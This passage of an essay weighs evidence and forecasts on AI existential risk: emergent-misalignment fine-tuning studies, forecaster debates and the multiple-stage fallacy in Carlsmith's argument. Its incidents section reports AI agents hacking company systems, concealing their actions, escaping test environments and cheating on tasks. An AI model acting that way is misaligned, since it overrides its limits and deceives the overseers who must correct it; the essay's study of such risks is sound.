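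Retraining a misaligned model on safe examples may be less reliable than it looked. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first the model seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples and to stay aligned from then on. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again. They concluded that both the misalignment and the recovery depend heavily on superficial features of the data. They studied only one model, so the result may not generalise to others.

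*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports the suspicion that the tendency can survive a repair. The bad persona was present in the model before fine-tuning on bad data, and no later edit to the model's weights removed it. But blocking the persona during fine-tuning prevented broad misalignment, which gives some support to optimists. The study used only one model.

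The widest comparison so far covers eight models and thirteen fine-tuning datasets. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, used 3,202 test items to measure eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They scored the change in each model from 0, for no change, to 1, for the worst possible result. Five of the eight models show the range:

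| Model | Average change | Change in deception |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 |

The two newest models, Gemma-4 and Qwen3.8, changed least, but this may not mean that developers are getting better at making models robust. Domingues and colleagues suspect that Qwen3.8 barely changed because its unusual architecture limited the effect of their fine-tuning method. Gemma-4 changed little on average, but its deception score of 0.425 means that a model that had deceived in 50% of cases would now deceive in about 71%.

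Their results also show that detecting misalignment can depend heavily on which questions researchers ask. Models trained on insecure code, the data that started this research, scored zero on average on the eight questions that researchers most often use to detect emergent misalignment. Yet the same models had become noticeably more discriminatory, a change that a researcher asking only those questions would have missed.

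The Alignment Difficulty premise is about how hard it is to train a model well. These experiments show how easily bad training can spoil a model, so none of them directly tests the premise.

### What do misbehaving agents show?

Incidents at AI companies are more direct evidence, because they involve systems that developers were trying to make safe. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026) describes a report that OpenAI published on 26 August. According to the report, OpenAI's agents broke into the company's own systems during internal tests, and some tried to conceal their actions. Some also escaped restricted test environments or worked with other agents, while others cheated on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. The misbehaviour culminated in a July breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source software.

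ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026) covered six reports that OpenAI released in September. In October, Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reported that the company had rated two of the new cases "critical" but had taken months to discover and disclose them.

Other companies have had problems like OpenAI's. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's published reports, three from an OpenAI blog post and two that companies shared anonymously. METR left out evaluations designed to elicit misbehaviour, so the incidents can't be dismissed as products of such tests. It also warned that companies might have missed or withheld much worse incidents. The list can't show how often agents misbehave, because it doesn't count the tasks they completed without trouble.

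Pessimists see these as early examples of what the argument predicted. Hacking into extra computers to pursue a plan is one of Carlsmith's illustrations of power-seeking. In *openai shares some alignment problems*, the blogger thezvi found nothing very unexpected in an earlier set of OpenAI disclosures, and considered that part of the problem. In thezvi's view, people had become so used to misaligned models that they reacted only when one got in the way of a planned release.

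The same blogger praised OpenAI for pausing internal use of the model while it built new safeguards, and for telling the public. Optimists can argue that the company found a fault and fixed it, as engineers do with other technologies. They can also apply Thorstad's distinction, since an agent that breaks rules to finish a task doesn't necessarily want lasting power over anyone. Pessimists will answer that a company that takes months to notice a critical incident might not notice a more capable system in time.

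On a strict reading of Carlsmith's definitions, the incidents support the pessimists, because developers were using agents that gained access in ways nobody had intended, at least during internal tests. But the premise also requires that agents without this flaw be *much harder* to build than agents with it, and the incidents don't show whether building them would take a scientific breakthrough or a few more months of careful work.

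### How shared evidence can leave people apart

Suppose two people put Alignment Difficulty at 75% and 15%. These are the figures that Lifland and Garfinkel gave in their reviews, but the example is not a claim about how either would react. Both people now see a result that they consider twice as likely if alignment is hard as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, each should double the odds they give the premise:

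- 75% is odds of 3 to 1. Doubling them gives 6 to 1, or about 86%.
- 15% is odds of 3 to 17. Doubling them gives 6 to 17, or about 26%.

They agree completely about what the evidence means, and each has changed their estimate by about 11 points. The gap between their estimates was 60 points and is still almost 60.

Now suppose the more sceptical person thinks the result is twice as likely if alignment is *not* especially hard, as an optimist might when a company catches and repairs a fault. Their odds fall to 3 to 34, or about 8%, while the other person's estimate still rises to 86%, so the same evidence widens the gap between them to 78 points.

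More evidence would eventually bring the two estimates together if both sides agreed on whether it supported the premise. After five results of the same strength, the estimates would be about 99% and 85%. But the results would have to be independent, and many studies of emergent misalignment share the same evaluation questions or similar training data. Someone who started at Thorstad's 0.1% would need about ten such results to reach 50%.

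### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the best test of whether argument can close the gap. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the institute's 2022 tournament. The other eleven were worried about AI, and most had been recommended by Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, or by the wider effective altruism community.

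People in the tournament may have disagreed because they hadn't engaged with each other's arguments. This project gave participants plenty of opportunity to do so. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated on a forum, held one-to-one video calls every two weeks and tried to summarise each other's views. Most of the sceptics also attended question sessions with AI risk specialists.

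The sceptics and the concerned group hardly converged. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics had little to do with that fall. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public were starting to take the risk seriously.

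Each group could summarise the other's best arguments fairly well, so lack of understanding doesn't explain the result. The groups' median probabilities that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity before 2100 were 32% and 1%, so the dispute wasn't only about whether a few people would survive in remote places.

The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their estimates. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the most promising ones, nearly all of which would have answers by 2030. The table gives the median answers for some of them. For comparison, the groups' starting estimates of the overall risk were 25% and 0.1%.

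| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens: concerned | Chance it happens: sceptics | Overall risk if it does: concerned | Overall risk if it does: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| Developers disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | 30% | 0.2% |
| Top superforecasters expect a technology that could cause human extinction to exist by 2100 | 40% | 20% | 25% | 0.75% |
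| The median superforecaster gives AI extinction at least a 5% chance | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| Experts agree on a solution to alignment in principle | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |

The concerned group's strongest cruxes were mostly about alignment and the opinions of people who study it. The sceptics gave more weight to lethal technology and demonstrations that AI seeks power. Each group would pay attention if people like themselves changed their minds. The five alignment researchers included Soares and Nanda, two of Carlsmith's reviewers, but the median sceptic would not have changed their view at all if three of the five had become much less worried.

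The METR question reduced disagreement the most, but only slightly. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a sceptic they call Blake, who put the overall risk at 0.2%, and a concerned participant they call Yael, who put it at 22.9%. If METR found the dangerous abilities, Yael would rise to 30.5% and Blake only to 0.22%, so they would be further apart. If it didn't, Yael would fall to 19.4% and Blake would barely change. When the two outcomes are weighted by how likely each seems, the pair's gap of nearly 23 percentage points is expected to shrink by a little over one point.

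These figures are rough because many participants spent only about ten minutes on each crux, and more time could change their answers a great deal. When asked to suppose that AI had killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events, the median concerned participant quickly put the overall risk at 37%. The median was 17% when participants thought about a similar question for about an hour. Rosenberg and colleagues also chose people who disagreed strongly, so their results don't show how far apart forecasters usually are.

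The project's questions were about extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, not disempowerment, so it can't provide new probabilities for Carlsmith's premises. It is more useful as evidence of how people respond to arguments and facts about AI.

### Do sceptics know the arguments?

Another possible explanation is that many AI experts have never properly encountered the case for worrying. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, most of them academics. Only 21% knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name.

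Their opinions formed two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could switch off any that misbehaved, and that talk of catastrophe was overblown. People in the second saw advanced AI as an agent that might resist control, and they tended to know more about AI safety. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people could always switch AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

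Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity rather than disagreement. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, so familiarity could equally be a result of concern. Familiarity with instrumental convergence also accounted for only about 5% of the variation in whether respondents thought catastrophic risks were overstated. About one in ten of the people Field invited replied, and those with strong views may have been more likely to reply.

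He also tested whether reading would change people's minds. Each person read one passage, such as a warning from Russell, an excerpt from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* or an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not enough to rule out chance. Reading a short passage is a much weaker test than eight weeks of debate, but the outcome was similar.

The safety researchers and the academics gave similar answers on whether advanced AI would develop a drive to preserve itself. On a scale from 1 to 5, the safety researchers' average agreement was 3.71 and the academics' was 3.35. They differed much more on whether people could always turn AI off, with averages of 1.29 and 2.93 respectively. These averages are imprecise because the sample included so few safety researchers, but they suggest that some experts expect AI to have dangerous drives and are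 relaxed because they expect people to stay in charge.

### Which explanation fits best?

Everyone in the collaboration answered the same carefully defined question and the medians still differed by a factor of more than 150, so vague wording can't be the main reason for the split. Vague wording probably matters more for Alignment Difficulty, because people can agree about what OpenAI's agents did and still disagree about whether such lapses count.

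Different starting points seem to explain the disagreement in the collaboration better. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that humans, who have survived for hundreds of thousands of years, would soon be wiped out, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that humans would go on safely beside something more intelligent than themselves. Experiments on today's models can't easily decide between those two views. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that the concerned group relied on theory because they were predicting a break with the past, and so had no precedent to cite.

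Different starting points alone wouldn't keep people disagreeing forever, as the five results in the Bayesian example show. They would also have to disagree about what the evidence means, and the collaboration's participants often did. Some concerned participants would have been reassured if METR had found dangerous abilities, because this would have shown that evaluators could detect them in time. Ten of the 22 said a year of economic growth above 15% would raise the risk of catastrophe, eight said it would lower the risk, and four said it would make no difference. People have also interpreted emergent misalignment differently, since it can look like proof that alignment is fragile or like a fault that developers can detect and repair.

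The hardest disagreement to resolve is about what AI systems will do once they become much more capable. Both groups thought it likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically important fields, with median probabilities of 88% and 90%. But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

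Current evidence from language models can't settle the alignment premise, because it comes from systems that people can still correct. Thorstad expects understanding to improve along with capability, so more capable systems should make fewer dangerous mistakes. A pessimist expects those systems to get better at appearing aligned. Both would predict that the next model will give an excellent answer to Thorstad's question about tumours, so the answer can't help anyone choose between the two views.

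Looking inside the models may be more informative. The internal features that Wang and colleagues found could distinguish misaligned copies of GPT-4o from aligned ones, sometimes before the models gave any misaligned answers in tests. If researchers could do this reliably for a system that was trying to appear aligned, optimists and pessimists would have a test for which they predict different results. So far, Wang and colleagues have shown it only for models they had made misaligned themselves.

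## Does multiplying six probabilities distort the answer?

The multiplication rule is sound. If the total is wrong, either some of the six probabilities are wrong or the catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. Yudkowsky considers long chains of premises a doomed method because anyone can make almost any event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages, which critics call the multiple-stage fallacy.

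The usual example, described in the Alignment Forum article *multiple stage fallacy*, is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, and gave him at most a 50% chance at each, or at most about 2% overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. His chance of passing the other two was about 25% on Silver's figures, but prediction markets had it at 75%.

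The 2% may have been reasonable in advance, since Trump's success surprised many people. Silver more likely went wrong in the last two figures. If Trump won the early contests, he was probably a much stronger candidate than Silver had assumed, so his chances later on would have been better than even.

### Three ways to get too low a number

Yudkowsky attributes the error to three habits, which Kaufman (2016) quotes in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* before defending the method. When people estimate a later stage, they don't fully imagine that the earlier ones have come true, even when they know they should. They prefer middling probabilities to extreme ones. They also overlook routes to the same outcome that skip a stage.

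The preference for middling figures can distort the result a lot by itself. Suppose someone believes that each of Carlsmith's six premises has a 90% chance of being true, given the ones before it, which makes the product 53%. If they write 75% each time because 90% sounds overconfident, the product falls to 18%. Taking the same 15 percentage points off a single estimate of the whole risk would lower it only from 53% to 38%.

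Estimating each premise as if the earlier ones were true matters most when the premises share a cause. Suppose Alignment Difficulty, High-Impact Failures and Disempowerment all depend on how careful people are with AI. Suppose also that people are equally likely to be careless, which makes each premise 90% likely, or careful, which makes each 10% likely. Anyone who considers the premises separately will give each 50% and get a product of 12.5%.

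But if the first premise comes true, people are probably careless, so the second is 82% likely. If both come true, the third is 89% likely. The correct product is about 36%, nearly three times as high.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares argued that the later probabilities should be so close to 100% that splitting the argument into more steps would hardly lower the total. He suspected that Carlsmith's 5% mostly reflected the number of steps. Six steps at 50% each give about 1.6%, and three give 12.5%, so Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two.

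Soares calculated 77% from three premises and 69% from six, and took the difference as a sign that he had made the same mistake. But the difference was small, and this is hardly a fair test because he expected the six-premise total to be lower before he calculated it.

### Should survival be the long list?

Soares's more basic objection was that Carlsmith had put the list on the wrong side. In Carlsmith's argument, catastrophe requires six things to be true, and humanity is safe if any one of them is false. Soares thought it more natural to ask what *survival* requires. He gave an example with three requirements:

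- at least 20 years to prepare
- a fairly easy alignment problem
- a research community that takes alignment seriously and is competent at it

Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might give these 50%, 75% and 60%. The product is a 22.5% chance of survival, which implies a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. Soares stressed that these were not his own figures. They show that a person who avoids extreme probabilities can end up optimistic or pessimistic depending on whether they list the conditions for catastrophe or for survival.

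Carlsmith found the example helpful but doubted that humanity needs to meet all three requirements. People might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, for instance, and a less competent research community might still solve an easy problem. If survival is certain when all three requirements are met and has a 40% chance otherwise, the overall chance of survival rises from 22.5% to 53.5%. The answer therefore depends heavily on how necessary each requirement is.

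The two lists have the same weakness. Carlsmith's product is a lower bound on the risk because a catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises were false, and Soares's product is a lower bound on the probability of survival if humanity could survive without meeting one of the three requirements. If the probability of catastrophe is at least 5% and the probability of survival is at least 22.5%, the risk could be anywhere from 5% to 77.5%.

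Lifland made a related objection in his review. In strategy board games, players often look for a "win condition", a position from which they are confident of winning before the game is over. He wanted people to ask how humanity could reach a similar position with AI, in which nobody will deploy a system that disempowers everyone. One possibility was for the main developers to slow down while safer AI systems helped with alignment research and policed dangerous ones.

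Suppose 20 developers each have an independent 5% chance of deploying a system that takes over. The risk looks small to a forecaster who considers one developer at a time, but the chance that at least one developer deploys such a system is 64%. Lifland thought forecasters would hesitate to give the very high probabilities this reasoning might justify, because such numbers feel overconfident.

Carlsmith agreed that his report could say more about the need for such a state. But he thought estimating the chance of a good future would bring in too many other questions, such as whether people would misuse aligned AI or die in an unrelated disaster. Lifland replied that people could ask which states are stable enough to prevent catastrophe without asking whether they are ideal. That narrower question seems a useful check on Carlsmith's estimate, though it would need its own list of requirements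 and could be biased in the same ways.

### When is a long list justified?

Carlsmith tried to reduce the bias by rewriting his argument with three premises, and again got about 5%. This is only weak evidence that using six premises hadn't lowered his answer, because he deliberately kept his estimates consistent. He also admitted that he was too used to the six-premise version for the exercise to remove much of the bias.

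Carlsmith also restated both versions as reasons for expecting humanity to be fine, which gave a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Soares pointed out that this didn't answer his objection, because humanity was still safe if any one of the reasons was true. Carlsmith explained that he had wanted to correct a different bias, the feeling that a careful person should give any dramatic claim a low probability.

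Carlsmith's main defence was that some events do require many things to happen. His example was a prediction that someone will win the lottery and soon afterwards, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. Anyone assessing that prediction should multiply several small probabilities. He thought the skill was in dividing an argument where it naturally divides and making any shared cause a separate premise. For example, if Trump kept winning because he was a very effective campaigner, forecasters should have directly estimated the chance that he was one.

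Carlsmith named three possible shared causes in his own argument: very fast AI progress, general incompetence, and the possibility that Yudkowsky is right about most things. But he saw little connection between how easy alignment is and either when advanced AI arrives or how well society responds. To the extent he is right, long lists of premises are less misleading than in the example about carelessness.

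He also doubted that many catastrophes would happen without all six premises being true. Nearly any story in which AI causes an existential catastrophe involves a trillion dollars of damage and the disempowerment of humanity. The main exceptions would therefore be cases without strong incentives, or cases where alignment was easy but people still got it wrong. He didn't think such cases made up more than half the risk. If they made up half, his 5% estimate would become 10%.

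Compressing the argument into a single claim is also risky, because it can hide how much has to happen. "AI will take over by 2070" assumes that people can build capable enough systems, that the systems will seek power, and that nobody will stop them. Kaufman argued that listing the steps makes people think about what could go wrong at each one. He noted that businesses routinely estimate what share of people will get through each stage of becoming a customer, and that multiplying those rates works much better than guessing the final number.

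Kaufman's comparison supports the method more than it supports Carlsmith's figures. A business can correct its estimate for each stage by watching thousands of customers, but nobody can observe how often misaligned AI systems that do a trillion dollars of damage go on to disempower humanity.

Listing many routes to disaster, instead of many requirements for it, can also distort the estimate. *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes how such a list makes an event look too likely. Five independent routes with a 20% chance each give a total risk of 67%, but if the true figure for each is 5%, the total is only 23%. A forecaster who is reluctant to assign very low probabilities will overestimate the risk this way. Carlsmith's list leads to an underestimate when the forecaster is reluctant to assign very high ones.

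### Did the superforecasters' two estimates agree?

In the September 2022 survey, twelve of the 18 superforecasters who stated the overall risk as a single number gave roughly their own product. These are the six exceptions:

| Forecaster | Own product | Stated risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI expert 4 | 0.007% | 5% |
| AI expert 9 | 0.4% | 15% |
| AI expert 10 | 0.005% | 0.1% |
| Generalist 1 | 2.8% | 5% |
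| Generalist 9 | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| Generalist 6 | 16% | 12% |

Five of the six experts stated a higher risk than the product of their premise probabilities, as the fallacy predicts. But the three largest gaps have other possible explanations. Experts 4 and 9 may have misread the later premises and given probabilities that weren't conditional. If so, they made an extreme version of the first mistake Yudkowsky describes, but because they misunderstood the question rather than because they failed to imagine something. Expert 10's row averages two sets of forecasts, so multiplying its probabilities doesn't reproduce either set's total.

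That leaves generalists 1 and 9, whose stated risks were about twice the products of their probabilities, and generalist 6, whose stated risk was lower than the product. Rounding 0.05% up to 0.1% would be enough to explain the gap for generalist 9.

The twelve matches are weak evidence that multiplying is harmless, because some of these forecasters may have multiplied their six probabilities to get their overall figure. Expert 1 put the risk at 0.000009%, and people rarely reach a number like that by intuition. Generalist 10, who answered "20% or around 0%", may have been reporting the results of two methods. Their six probabilities multiply to about 0.0002%, which fits "around 0%", but the published table includes no explanation of the 20%.

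Kokotajlo, one of the earlier reviewers, worried about the fallacy and gave an overall risk about one and a half times the product of his probabilities. Corrections of this size matter, but they are much smaller than the differences between forecasters, whose estimates range from about a millionth of a percent to more than 77%.

### How conditions complicate re-estimates

News about one premise should often change a forecaster's figures for later ones. In the example about carelessness, suppose a series of reckless product launches raises the chance that people are careless from 50% to 80%. The first premise rises from 50% to 74%, but the second rises only from 82% to 88%, and the third from 89% to 90%. The later figures change little because they are conditional on the earlier premises being true, which already makes carelessness likely. A forecaster who leaves the estimate for Disempowerment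 almost unchanged after a worrying year may therefore have fully accounted for that year.

The probability of a later premise can fall when a forecaster becomes more worried. A forecaster might consider 100 possible futures and expect alignment to be much harder in 50 of them. AI disempowers humanity in ten of those 50, so the conditional probability of disempowerment is 20%. Reports of misbehaving AI agents then persuade her that alignment will be much harder in 80 futures. AI disempowers humanity in only two of the 30 additional futures, because people contain the faults in most of them. She now expects disempowerment in 12 futures instead of ten, but her conditional probability has fallen to 15%, or 12 out of 80.

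Could this explain why the superforecaster panel lowered its last three medians while raising its first three? As a rough test, suppose every future that the panel added to the earlier premises was one in which the later harm didn't happen. That gives the largest fall this explanation can produce without any new optimism about the futures the panel already had in mind:

| Premise | September 2022 | Lowest figure from this effect alone | May 2023 |
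|---|---|---|---|
| High-Impact Failures | 30% | 21% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 13.5% | 11% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 76.5% | 76.5% | 40% |

The effect could explain all of the fall in High-Impact Failures but less than a third of the fall in Disempowerment. It can't explain the change in Catastrophe, because the product of the probabilities up to Disempowerment fell between the two dates, which made the condition for Catastrophe harder to meet.

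This remains a hypothesis even for High-Impact Failures, because the calculation treats the panel's medians as one person's beliefs and the panel gained twelve members between the two dates. The calculation does show that the figure for High-Impact Failures could fall without anyone becoming more confident about preventing disasters.

Forecasters who have learned nothing new about AI may also raise their figures to correct for the fallacy, as Carlsmith may have done in 2022.

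### What would a reliable re-estimate need?

In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger compared forecasts of existential risk to economic surveys in which forecasters have regularly predicted inflation, growth and unemployment since the 1960s. He wanted researchers to be able to track forecasts of existential risk in the same way.

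For Carlsmith's premises, the organisers would have to ask the same people both times, or at least report returning members' answers separately from those of new members. They would also need to date every answer so that readers could tell which forecasts came after a major AI release.

The wording and definitions would have to stay the same, including what counts as strategic awareness. The drawback of keeping the 2070 deadline is that the forecast period shrinks, from 49 years for a forecast made in 2021 to 39 for one made in 2031. Organisers could add a second question about the 50 years after each survey, so readers could separate the effect of the shrinking period from a real change of mind.

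Forecasters should both multiply their probabilities for the six premises and estimate the overall risk directly, without calculating either figure from the other. Organisers could randomly assign half the panel to estimate the overall risk before seeing the premises and the other half to do so afterwards. If the first group gave much higher answers, that would be evidence that working through the premises lowers people's estimates, though not that the lower figure is wrong.

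Finally, the organisers should publish each person's answers, anonymously if necessary, so that readers can multiply each person's probabilities before taking the median. It would also help to ask forecasters in how many of 100 possible futures the first premise is true, then the first two together, and so on. Carlsmith's 2021 estimates would come to about 65, 52, 21, 14, 5 and 5. If a forecaster's conditional probability for Disempowerment fell while the number of futures with disempowerment rose, readers would see that the forecaster had become more worried.
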